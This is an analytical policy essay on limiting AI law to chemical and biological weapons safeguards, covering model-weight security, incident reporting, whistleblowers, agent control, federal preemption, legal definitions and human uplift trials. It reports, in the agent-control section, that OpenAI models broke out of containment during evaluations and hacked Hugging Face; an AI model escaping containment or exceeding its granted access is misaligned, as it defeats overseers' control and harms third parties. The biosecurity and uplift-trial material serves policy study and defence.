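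On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were not ready for such a theft. Two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that security assessments placed both companies at or just below level 3 on RAND's five-level scale. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) explains that defences at this level may stop ordinary criminals but could fail against skilled government hackers. Reuters could not independently verify the Financial Times report, according to its account in Daily Sabah. But Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, said on the record that neither fully reaches level 3. Anthropic had also acknowledged in an August risk report that its measures were insufficient against sophisticated insiders and the most advanced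 state hackers, and it maintained that no leading developer had reached the required level.

Nobody has produced evidence that Chinese hackers have stolen either company's models. This is only mildly comforting, because copying a file leaves the original in place, and a company that cannot keep out a skilled intelligence service may also fail to notice one. The public might learn of a theft only when the model turned up somewhere else.

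The weapons risk added by a theft depends on who ends up with the model. States are the most likely thieves, and they probably gain the least from AI relative to what they can already do. The danger would be greater if the thief passed the model on or published it, since people with far fewer resources could then use it.

Rosen told the Financial Times that better security could slow development, because companies would have to isolate systems from outside networks, strengthen controls on their supply chains and restrict what employees can see. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and moved dozens of employees to security work, according to the Israeli news site ynet's *חשש בארה"ב*. In ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), OpenAI says model security is one of its main priorities and that it uses several layers of protection.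 Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thinks the laboratories "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

Even if a legislature limits the security duty to models that cross a weapons threshold, developers must secure each of those models in full, because they cannot secure only the part that contains knowledge of biology. This weakens the argument that a weapons-only regime is cheap.

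### Without incident reports

Officials and other developers learn about attempts at misuse from incident reports. Without these reports, each developer could still monitor its own users but would not know what its competitors had seen. Someone blocked by one company could start again with another, and neither would have any reason to connect the two sets of requests.

Outsiders now learn of attempts to get AI help with enhancing pathogens or toxins mostly when a company chooses to publish them. In the five cases that Anthropic disclosed, users had hidden which country they were in while asking for such help, according to War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*. If Anthropic had not disclosed these cases, outsiders would have had little way of knowing that they had happened.

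Defining what companies must report is hard. In 2022, Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, and Khan notes that four years later "reportable incident" still had no settled definition. She expects similar trouble with "critical safety incident", the phrase in OpenAI's plan. A weapons-only rule would be easier to define, because "a suspected attempt to get help with a chemical or biological weapon" covers much less. It would still need a deadline, a named recipient and rules on confidentiality. A reporting duty would do little about open-weight models, because their developers cannot see how people use them.

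### Without protection for whistleblowers

A regulator learns much of what it knows about a developer from the developer itself. Khan points out that under OpenAI's plan, a company would write its own safety framework, report on how well it had followed it and decide what to redact. The proposed annual audit would check whether the company had complied with its framework, but not whether the report was complete or the redactions justified. An employee may be the only person who knows that a weapons test went badly and has a reason to tell someone. If the company can dismiss that employee, its reports can no longer be relied on to be truthful, and outsiders are unlikely to notice.

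Khan considers whistleblower protection one of the easiest to legislate, because Congress can copy from financial law and from California's SB 53, a law on frontier models that already protects AI whistleblowers. The hard part for a weapons-only regime is deciding which reports to protect. If an engineer reported that too many people can copy a model's weights, the company could argue that the law does not cover the report because it does not mention biology. Legislators would have to protect reports about any duty on which the weapons safeguards depend, including security.

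### Without control of agents

Most protections against misuse are designed for a person typing a request and a model answering it, but an agent can carry out a long series of steps. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), an issue brief from an industry body, warns that agents may increasingly coordinate several biological tools across a project, from scientific reasoning and planning to laboratory automation. A safeguard that checks each request separately could allow every step of a harmful project. The developer would notice only if it kept records of what its agents did and someone reviewed those records as a whole.

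Agents can also exceed the access that their developers gave them. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of containment during internal evaluations and hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as Transformer reported. The incident didn't involve biology, but limits on access to dangerous tools or data only work if an agent stays within them. A hacked company may notice the intrusion, but there may be no victim to raise the alarm while someone uses an agent to design a pathogen.

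Containment is the hardest duty to fit into a narrow regime because it is a general engineering problem. Khan's point that loss of control lacks accepted measures also applies directly to it. Instead of setting a general standard, a legislature could reasonably require only records of what agents do and tight limits on their access to biological and chemical tools and to laboratory equipment.

### RAND's layers and the attackers they can stop

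A legislature that kept all five supporting duties would still not stop every kind of attacker. RAND's August 2026 strategy, *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, compares what different attackers can do at each step from the first idea to a finished weapon, and looks for places to obstruct them. RAND's press release groups the strategy's nine measures as follows.

| Aim | Measures | Attackers mainly affected |
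|---|---|---|
| Restrict information and AI tools | Three, including safeguards for open models and managed access to sensitive systems | Individuals with few resources |
| Restrict materials | One: wider screening of products and customers | Individuals with few resources |
| Detect misuse | Two: real-time monitoring of AI use, and sharing of warning signs | Determined actors who get round the restrictions |
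| Deter | Three: early warning, attribution and rapid outbreak response | Well-funded groups and states |

A state can train its own scientists, make its own materials and perhaps build or steal its own model. Homeland Security Newswire, summarising the strategy, reports RAND's view that such actors "might be immune to access controls" and that the defender has to change what they expect to gain. In simplified form, a government might value an attack at

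$$V = sB - aC$$

where $s$ is the chance that the attack achieves its purpose, $B$ is what the government would gain from that, $a$ is the chance that others identify the attacker and $C$ is the cost of their response. A refusal by a chatbot barely changes any of these for a state with its own weapons programme. A fast response to an outbreak lowers $s$, and better forensic work raises $a$. If $V$ falls below zero, the government has no reason to attack. The Belfer Center makes a similar proposal under the name "deterrence by resilience". States already have some reason to hold back, since biological weapons are unwieldy and imprecise, as CNAS notes.

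The calculation assumes that the attacker minds being caught. An apocalyptic group may not, and if it also has money, it may get past many of the access controls. RAND's two detection measures are probably the most useful against such a group because they could let the authorities intervene before an attack. They depend heavily on the incident reports and monitoring that a careless legislature might cut.

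RAND's list partly supports a narrow regime, since none of its nine measures requires rules on hiring, advertising or most other uses of AI. But an AI law could supply at most five of the nine, namely the restrictions on AI tools and the detection measures. The rest depend on suppliers, public health agencies and intelligence services. The strategy is also about biological attacks, so measures such as rapid outbreak response would not help against a chemical one. RAND warns that some measures will take years to build and that several lose effectiveness if the United States acts alone.

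### When state law ends before federal law works

A federal regime with all the right duties could still leave a gap if it preempted state law too early. OpenAI's plan would copy the main elements of frontier AI laws from California, New York and Illinois into federal law and then preempt the states. Congress can preempt state law on the day a bill takes effect, but the federal regime would need test methods, staff and qualified assessors, which Khan expects to take years. If preemption came first, California's SB 53 and its penalties would stop applying to the risks that the federal law covered, while the new regime could not yet test models.

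OpenAI's plan says CAISI needs enough expertise and capacity before tests become mandatory, but it does not delay preemption until then. Even once tests were mandatory, CAISI could not block a release. If it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty, so the safeguard would be weakest when testers had the most work. Khan suggests a limited extension instead of automatic permission. She also questions the need for a private industry of certified assessors, since there are only about five frontier developers and officials could do the testing themselves. A draft House bill implied about $100 million a year for CAISI. Khan thinks the main difficulty at that level of funding would be paying scarce experts and building classified computing systems.

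The FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, raised the same problem. It would let the government suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and would put a new Commerce Department official in charge of enforcement. In *AI #179 Part 2*, thezvi objected that the bill would preempt the states permanently even if that official did nothing or the means of enforcement were not ready. He said he had not yet analysed the full bill, so his reading is tentative and needs to be checked against the text.

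### The reply that a patchwork protects badly

Supporters of preemption can answer that state law is a poor safeguard. An attacker can be in any state or outside the country, and the state rules do not form a national system. Khan herself notes that the state laws, the voluntary commitments and the European code do not share definitions, thresholds or reporting formats. Fu and Phillips-Robins found in September 2025 that the few state bills aimed at frontier developers mostly required transparency and added few substantive duties. A developer with weak safeguards could comply with such a law as long as it described them accurately.

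This is a good argument for federal law. Fu and Phillips-Robins also think the case for federal law is strongest for model development, starting with national security risks. But they found that the feared chaos of conflicting state rules had not occurred, and that Congress does not usually preempt state law without a federal replacement. The Supreme Court has held that, to preempt state law, Congress must at least create a federal scheme regulating the private actors involved. Such a scheme can become law long before anyone is ready to run it. Until officials can enforce its duties, state duties that they can enforce are worth more, even if they are weaker.

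When food companies complained about conflicting state rules on nutrition labels, Congress compromised by setting a single national standard that states could enforce but not change. A weapons carve-out could work the same way, with state attorneys general enforcing the federal duties while the federal testers build up their capacity. Either way, state duties should stay in force until their federal replacements are working.

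The dependence objection therefore succeeds in part. Legislators can drop rules on discrimination, advertising and consumer disclosure without weakening the protection against weapons, but some of what they have to keep will apply to a developer's whole model or company. The minimum, in addition to the duty to block weapons assistance, is:

- tests of dangerous chemical and biological abilities and of the safeguards against them, before release and by someone independent of the developer;
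- security for the weights of any model that crosses a weapons threshold, strong enough for the attackers likely to want it;
- prompt, confidential reports of suspected weapons misuse and of stolen weights to a named authority that can warn other developers;
- protection for employees who report a failure in any of these duties, whether or not the report mentions weapons;
- records of what agents do, and limits on their access to biological and chemical tools and laboratory equipment.

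## Defining the carve-out in law

A legislature that requires testing and security for models above a weapons threshold has to define which models those are, what counts as help with a weapon, and how much harm has to be at stake.

California (in SB 53), New York (in the RAISE Act, which it later amended) and Illinois (in SB 315) have already written such definitions. In Congress, Obernolte, a Republican, and Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. Its safety provisions became their FRONTIER Act a month later.

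The central term in these texts is "catastrophic risk". The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) defines it as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will cause mass casualties or enormous property damage by helping with a CBRN weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A weapons carve-out needs only the part about weapons, so a legislature could copy that part and leave out the others.

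The definition only determines what a developer must plan for, publish and report. Nothing in these US texts directly prohibits a developer from releasing a model that helps with weapons, so a legislature that wants developers to block such help would have to add that duty.

| Text | Models covered | Developers covered | Help with weapons | Harm | Exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Foundation models above 10²⁶ operations | Any developer of such a model; more duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | California: "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident | California: information available in similar form from a source other than a foundation model; lawful federal activity; harm to which the model did not materially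 contribute |
| Draft Great American AI Act | The same | Revenue above $50 million; more duties above $500 million | Assistance "that is not publicly available" in developing or releasing a CBRN weapon | The same figures, without the words "single incident" | Lawful federal activity |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | The same | Any developer of such a model; more duties in two higher tiers based on revenue and AI spending | As in the draft, with cyber weapons added | The same figures, from a single incident | As in California |
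| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | General-purpose models presumed to pose systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, or designated by the Commission | No revenue test | Making CBRN attacks or accidents significantly easier or more damaging | No fixed number | No similar list |

Anthropic's discussion draft for a federal law uses the same scale of harm as the US texts: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The texts differ more in the other columns.

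### Which developers and models

Engineers commonly estimate the computing power used to train a language model as

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens, the small pieces of text or other data on which the model trains. A model with a trillion parameters reaches $10^{26}$ operations after about 17 trillion tokens.

A compute threshold is convenient because a developer knows roughly where its model will fall before training starts, and an official can check the figure without testing the model for weapons capabilities. But it measures the size of the training run, which is only loosely related to danger. Developers also keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute, so over time more capable models fall below a fixed threshold.

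The *FRONTIER Act* (Obernolte, 2026) lets a new Commerce Department official adjust the threshold in light of "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency" but, oddly, only by raising it. If a new training method let a developer reach a dangerous ability with a tenth of the computing, the official would have to ask Congress to lower the threshold.

Revenue tests spare small companies the cost of compliance. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the state laws use revenue only to decide which companies have the heavier duties. The June draft also uses it to decide which companies have any duties, so a start-up that had raised billions of dollars, trained an enormous model and sold nothing yet would have none. The July bill partly corrects this by making the start-up publish a report on its model and report serious incidents. But the start-up would not need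 a safety framework (a published plan for managing catastrophic risk) until it had earned more than $50 million in revenue over three years, however much it had spent.

The alternative is a capability test, which covers a model because of what it can do. Executive Order 14409 uses one for hacking. The EU uses both a compute threshold and a capability test, since the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold if the model is capable enough. A capability test is closer to what legislators care about, but someone has to test a model before anyone knows whether the law applies to it. A small firm could honestly say it didn't know whether its model was covered, and there are still no agreed methods for CBRN tests.

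Legislators could use computing power to decide which developers must test their models, and the test results to decide which must add safeguards. They could also set a lower compute threshold for biology, as the Biden order did. Its general reporting threshold was $10^{26}$ operations, but its threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data was $10^{23}$, a thousand times lower. None of the current US texts has kept the biology threshold.

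### What counts as help

Under the June draft, the test is whether the assistance is publicly available. This differs from a test of uplift, though it seems a sensible way to protect ordinary teaching and research. A model could select the relevant facts from library sources, put them in order and explain why the user's last attempt failed. That help might greatly raise the user's chance of success, even though every fact in it was public. A developer could argue that such help falls outside the definition, while a regulator could reply that the tailored advice was not itself available anywhere.

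California's phrase, "expert-level assistance", fits this case better because it describes the quality of the help. Its exclusion for public information is also narrower, since it covers only information available in a "substantially similar form", and personal troubleshooting probably isn't available in that form. But a novice may not need expert-level help. Help at the level of a good graduate student could be enough to get someone past a difficult stage, and a developer could say that this help was not expert-level.

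The EU's code comes closest to the idea of uplift. Its test is whether a model significantly lowers the barriers for malicious actors or increases the damage they could do. That covers both a novice who could not otherwise start and a specialist who could make a worse weapon. However, what counts as "significantly" is a matter of judgement, so two developers with the same test results could reach different conclusions.

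The public-availability test also has the same baseline problem as uplift. Once an open-weight model gives dangerous help, a later model that offers the same help arguably adds nothing new. One careless release could then weaken every other developer's legal duties. California's exclusion avoids this by counting only sources "other than a foundation model". The FRONTIER Act copies the exclusion but still describes weapons assistance as "not publicly available", so developers might still be able to make this argument under that Act.

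Neither federal text defines a chemical or biological weapon. Courts would probably look to existing criminal law, which depends heavily on why someone has a toxic chemical or pathogen. A definition based largely on purpose covers weapons that nobody has thought of yet, which is important because AI models can propose molecules and proteins that are on no government's list. But developers have difficulty judging a user's purpose from a conversation, especially when the user is lying.

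A fixed list is much easier to apply than a general description, because a developer can build tests around it and a supplier can check orders against it. But a list goes out of date, and it also covers the many scientists who study listed substances for good reasons. The Chemical Weapons Convention uses both methods. It prohibits any toxic chemical intended for a prohibited purpose, and it keeps separate lists for declarations and inspections. A carve-out could likewise use a general description for the legal duty and lists, partly confidential if necessary, for testing and screening.

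### How much harm, and when

A threshold of 50 casualties keeps the law focused on disasters, but it suits contagious pathogens better than chemical weapons, since many plausible chemical attacks would cause fewer than 50. Even the 2001 anthrax letters, with 22 victims, would have fallen below the threshold. The cost of decontaminating buildings might have met the property test, if a court counted it as property damage.

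The words "single incident" narrow the threshold further. Suppose one model helped several people who did not know each other, and each injured 20 others. Under the June draft, all the casualties could be added together. Under the state laws and the FRONTIER Act, each attack would probably be a separate incident, and none would reach the threshold of 50.

These numbers describe a risk, so a developer's planning duties apply even if nobody has died. Incident reporting is often different, because the state laws generally require actual harm before an event becomes a "critical safety incident", as the Future of Privacy Forum notes. In California, the theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or injury, while both federal texts count the theft itself. A report made only after someone has been hurt or killed would be too late to warn other developers, and with a contagious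 pathogen the first deaths might come weeks after its release.

The federal texts also say how much risk is acceptable. A developer's safeguards are good enough if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of each. In simplified form, a model passes if

$$B > pH$$

where $B$ is its expected benefit, $p$ is the added probability of a catastrophe and $H$ is the harm the catastrophe would do. Take an invented model that brings $20 billion in benefits and adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of another pandemic as costly as COVID-19. With $13.8 trillion in lost output, the expected loss is $13.8 billion, so the model passes, even if a cheap safeguard would have removed most of the risk.

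That calculation leaves out the value of the lives lost, and including it could change the answer. But a popular general-purpose model has enormous benefits unrelated to weapons, and the test would still let a developer weigh all of them against the weapons risk. A better rule for a carve-out would compare the burden of each additional safeguard with the risk it removes.

### Three cases

Suppose a student asks a frontier model why a class of compounds is poisonous, and it gives an answer found in undergraduate textbooks. None of the definitions treats this as weapons assistance, because the information is public, the help is not expert-level, and the answer does not significantly lower any barrier. A developer would have no legal reason to block it.

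Suppose the same user comes back every day for a month. The model never reveals a secret, but it corrects the user's mistakes and adapts its advice to the user's equipment. California's wording probably covers the risk of such help if the advice is good enough, and the European wording covers it if the barrier falls significantly. The June draft may not, because the developer could point to a public source for each fact. To close this gap, legislators could exclude only public information itself and state that selecting, combining or adapting it can still count as assistance.

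**A small firm releases a powerful biology model.** The firm, which has $5 million in revenue, trains a model with 20 billion parameters on 3 trillion tokens of biological data and publishes the weights. Training takes about $3.6 \times 10^{23}$ operations, roughly 1/280 of the US threshold and 1/28 of the European one. No text in the table covers the model, although the compute threshold in the revoked Biden order would have covered it.

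A carve-out would need a separate category for biological models, because lowering the compute threshold would not be enough. The US texts apply only to a "foundation model", which must be trained on broad data, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A model that only reads and writes genetic sequences might not meet this definition at any size. The EU's rules have a similar limit because they apply to general-purpose models. The new category should preferably depend on a test of dangerous abilities, since without one it could burden hundreds of university projects that pose very little risk.

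**A large developer's blocking system is off.** The company earns $10 billion a year and runs a classifier that blocks weapons requests to its largest model. During a surge in traffic, an engineer turns the classifier off to speed up the service, and it stays off for two days. Nobody finds any sign of misuse.

Every text in the table covers this company and its model, but the state laws probably don't require a report, since nobody was hurt. The June draft seems to require one, because it counts "a failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures" as a critical safety incident, though the company's lawyers could argue that a system someone switched off on purpose did not fail. If so required, the company would have 15 days to report the incident, or 24 hours if there was an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

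The FRONTIER Act dropped that item, perhaps because the item, read literally, could have required a report every time one user got round a safeguard. The July bill would still require the company to report catastrophic risk arising from its model, but the company would first have to conclude that two days without a classifier had created such a risk.

The company might also have broken the law by departing from its published safety framework, which both federal texts and California require large developers to follow. If the company promised in its framework that the classifier would always run, turning it off is a violation, but if it promised only "appropriate safeguards", it has a defence. In Europe the duty to reduce systemic risk continues after release, so the company would have to show that its other safeguards were sufficient. A carve-out could remove this uncertainty by requiring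 a report whenever a required weapons safeguard stops working for more than a short, fixed time, whatever the cause.

### The three-year preemption clause

The June draft would also limit what states can do about these gaps. For three years, no state could create, keep or enforce a law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) notes that Trahan had already faced significant pushback over the idea. The proposed preemption is much narrower than the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that the Senate rejected 99 to 1 in July 2025.

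"Development" means what a developer does before deployment, including deciding whether a model meets safety or capability thresholds. A state therefore could not require weapons-related tests of a model before its release. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that, according to Trahan's office, the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized".

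As under the White House's March framework, states could still enforce generally applicable laws, and victims could still sue under the common law. States could also regulate what happens at or after deployment. As written, this would let a state require the company in the third case to keep its classifier on.

How much room this leaves is uncertain. Bullock (2026) points out in *Congress Should Do Something* that no existing preemption law uses the words "specifically regulating", and he expects courts to look more at what a state law does than at how the state describes it. The Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling meat from mistreated pigs because the ban effectively regulated slaughterhouses, which only federal law could do. A state law requiring chatbots to refuse weapons requests might fail for the same reason, since developers mostly teach models to refuse during training.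 A law requiring a separate classifier would have a better chance of surviving.

The clause would also block state rules on the development of any AI model, while the draft's federal safety duties apply only above $10^{26}$ operations and $50 million in revenue. The small biology firm would have no federal duties, and no state could make it test its model before release. This is the draft's most serious fault for weapons safeguards, because it would prevent states from protecting against a danger that Congress had not addressed.

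Like the White House, supporters such as Representative Erin Houchin object to fifty different sets of state rules (quoted in *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, Jay Obernolte's office, 2026). The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure rests on the group's own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, so it is little help in judging the cost of a few weapons safeguards.

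A better argument for federal law is that states lack the capacity to do this work. Bullock says xAI complies with California's law by publishing a bare-bones framework, and that the state has no realistic way to demand more. The draft would let the Commerce Department set minimum standards for these frameworks. It would also require outside audits. These could start as late as a year after the law took effect and would end with the preemption clause two years later, unless Congress renewed them.

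Critics mostly object to stopping states from acting while the technology changes so quickly. Liz Shuler, president of the trade union federation AFL-CIO, and Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation both made this case in MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that the Democratic co-chairs of a House commission on AI went further, saying the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah: "Three years is a lifetime in AI."

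However, Fiefia would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government. He mainly wants states to keep their power over children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. Weapons safeguards may therefore be the easiest part of state AI law to trade for a federal rule, if that rule covers the same developers and requires at least as much of them. Bullock calls the draft the best federal framework so far, but he thinks it would do more harm than good as written, largely because it would block stronger laws that states might pass between 2027 and 2029. He would accept a clause that replaced only the state laws on catastrophic risk.

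The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk from frontier AI, independent audits and incident reporting, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Lori Trahan's office (2026). A state rule for small biology models would probably survive, because those models are not frontier models under the bill. A direct duty to block weapons assistance might also survive, because it is not obviously transparency, auditing or reporting. The summary gives no end date for the preemption.

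In November Trahan proposed turning the clause into "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. By the end of the month she had released a summary of this further change but not the full text. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

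A federal floor would let California keep its law wherever that law is stricter, and let any state add a threshold for biological models. But developers could again face different rules in different states, which the industry wanted preemption to prevent. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, who spoke on the same panel as Fiefia, suggested that Congress match the strongest state protections and let courts resolve direct conflicts. If Congress did that for chemical and biological weapons, states would have little reason to add their own rules, except for models the federal definition missed.

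## Measuring uplift with human trials

Whether a model counts as dangerous under most of these definitions depends on what a person could do with its help. Researchers can't determine this by testing the model alone, because people ask the wrong questions, misread good advice and make mistakes in hands-on work. They therefore run human uplift trials, in which they give an AI system to one group, withhold it from a similar group, and compare how well the two groups do the same task.

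Few human trials have measured uplift, and their results seem to contradict each other. AI has made novices several times as likely to get the right answer on written and computer tasks, but it made no clear difference in the largest laboratory trial. Supporters and opponents of weapons safeguards can each cite a result that suits them, so it helps to know how the researchers got these results.

### How researchers build a trial

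The participants stand in for an attacker, so researchers have to decide how much prior knowledge to allow. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, admitted only people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main laboratory techniques. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a study that set both a minimum and a maximum level of prior knowledge. The study's staff vetted each applicant by hand and assigned people to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear tasks according to what they knew.

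Random assignment should even out differences in talent and effort, but it often fails in small groups. Skill with chatbots is a particular problem, because a model could look better than it is if the group using it has more experienced users. The CBRN study tried to give its three groups similar proportions of people at each level of chatbot experience. Hong and colleagues instead gave all participants four hours of training in using language models before assigning them to groups.

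The comparison group can usually use the internet but not AI. This is now hard to arrange, because search engines put AI summaries above their results. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on the study's devices and on its network. They also blocked email and messaging, and let participants read discussion forums but not post questions. Even so, four of the 76 people in the comparison group later reported using AI occasionally. Leaving these four out did not change the conclusions.

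Comparing AI users with an internet-only group shows what AI contributes as a whole. To find out what one new model adds, researchers would need another group using an older or open-weight model.

Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they need a harmless proxy task that calls for similar skills. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, participants used low-risk materials on tasks that did not feed into one another. This kept the trial safe, but it left out the work of connecting the stages, which a real attacker would have to do. A planning trial can stay closer to the real subject because its product is a document that researchers can keep secret, but someone with a good plan would still have a lot of work to do to produce a weapon.

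The length of a trial can favour either group. In a trial of a few hours, the group with AI may do better simply because AI is quick, whereas over several weeks the group without it has time to catch up.

Researchers can either count only finished tasks or give partial credit for each step. Finished tasks are closer to what matters, but they provide little data if hardly anyone finishes. Partial credit can detect smaller effects, though a nearly complete project may be worthless to an attacker. Under either method, graders should not know who had AI, and researchers should register their main measure in advance so that they cannot pick a more striking one later. Hong and colleagues took both precautions. But participants always know which group they are in, since there is no placebo for a chatbot.

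### The laboratory trial with 153 novices

Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran this trial from June to August 2025. It recruited 153 people in the Boston area, most of them undergraduates. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. One group had only the internet, while the other also had the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

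The five tasks together modelled the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants had to measure small volumes of liquid accurately, grow cells, assemble DNA, produce a harmless virus and measure a quantity of RNA. The trial's main measure of success was completing the core sequence of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. For each task, participants received a goal but no instructions. They chose materials from a stock list that included irrelevant items, and they could try as often as they liked.

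Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%). The 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions counted as failures. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant, meaning chance could fairly easily have produced them. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group.

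Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 79.7% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 62.5% of the group without AI, a statistically significant difference. This is suggestive, but the researchers tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of comparisons, which raises the odds of getting at least one such result by chance. The AI group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average.

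People with AI generally got further before they failed. Hong and colleagues split four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the group without AI completed the step. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes this as a positive trend but reports no statistically significant advantage from AI on the core tasks. The eight-week trial was too short to show whether an attacker with more time would turn early progress into success or just fail at a later step.

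Between the second and eighth weeks, participants who had AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those in the internet group became more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. People who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded an image for a model to analyse.

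### How much uplift the trial could have missed

Only nine people in this trial completed the core sequence, so chance could have affected the result too much to conclude that AI does not help novices make viruses. If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have come out ahead.

A confidence interval shows how much room there is. With $p_1$ for the AI group and $p_0$ for the internet group, the observed difference is

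$$p_1 - p_0 = \frac{4}{77} - \frac{5}{76} = 0.052 - 0.066 = -0.014$$

or 1.4 percentage points in favour of the internet group. The standard error, a measure of how much this difference would vary if researchers repeated the trial with new people, is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{77} + \frac{p_0(1-p_0)}{76}} \approx 0.038$$

An approximate 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed difference:

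$$-0.014 \pm 1.96 \times 0.038 \quad\Rightarrow\quad -0.088 \text{ to } 0.061$$

If researchers repeated the trial many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true difference. The data are compatible with AI lowering the success rate by almost nine points or raising it by about six. This simple formula is not very accurate when successes are rare. Hong and colleagues used a method better suited to small numbers, which gave an interval from −9.9 to 6.9 points.

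If the internet group's true success rate was close to the observed 6.6%, a gain of 6.9 points would mean AI had doubled it. The interval for the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the internet group's runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial gives no good evidence of uplift on the core sequence, but it cannot rule out that AI doubled a novice's chances.

The researchers had planned for many more successes. They sized the trial on the assumption that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish. Experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction) were more pessimistic but still expected 12% and 27%. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A government that required a statistically significant result before acting would have relied on a test that was more likely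 than not to miss an effect of this size.

By the standard formula, a trial would need about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 6.6% to 13.2%. That is more than three times as many as Active Site had. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, puts the cost of Active Site's trial at $1.9 million. If costs rose in proportion to the number of participants, the larger trial would cost about $6 million, which is a lot for a university laboratory but very little for a government or a large AI developer.

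Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied a novice's chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4. Given the model's assumptions, there is a 95% probability that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62 (the credible interval), and an 85.5% probability that AI helped at all. The upper limit happens to be the same as in the earlier interval for the core sequence.

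The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, so the estimate deserves less weight than a planned result. Cubing 1.4 also does not give the uplift for the three core tasks in sequence. The same model estimated a ratio of only 1.32 for the sequence, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. A modest benefit is most likely, but a small loss or a more than twofold gain is still possible.

### Wrong advice in the transcripts

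The November 2026 SecureBio and RAND analysis that found so much wrong advice used transcripts from this trial. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, concentrates on assembling DNA. Participants first had to work out on a computer which pieces of DNA to use and how to join them. A language model should have been most useful here, because this step required no skill with laboratory equipment.

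Of the 77 people with AI, 60 requested materials and 12 finished the task. When Rodriguez and colleagues checked the laboratory notebooks, they found that only 29 of the 60 had an approach that could have worked. Another 27 had used the wrong pieces in their final attempt, and four had used the wrong method. The original analysis had counted 56 people as having requested the right materials, although many of them had asked for several pieces, only some of which were right. That count made it look as though 44 people had the right plan but failed in the lab.

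Among novices with a workable plan, therefore, 12 out of 29 (41%) succeeded at the bench, about twice the rate of 12 out of 56 (21%) that the original figures suggested. This weakens the argument that tacit knowledge kept AI from helping but does not refute it, since 17 of the 29 still failed.

If all 60 people who requested materials had received a workable plan, and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 of the 77 (32%) would have finished, compared with 18% of the internet group. This rough estimate of what better advice might have achieved is probably too optimistic, because the 29 people who found a workable approach may also have been the most careful.

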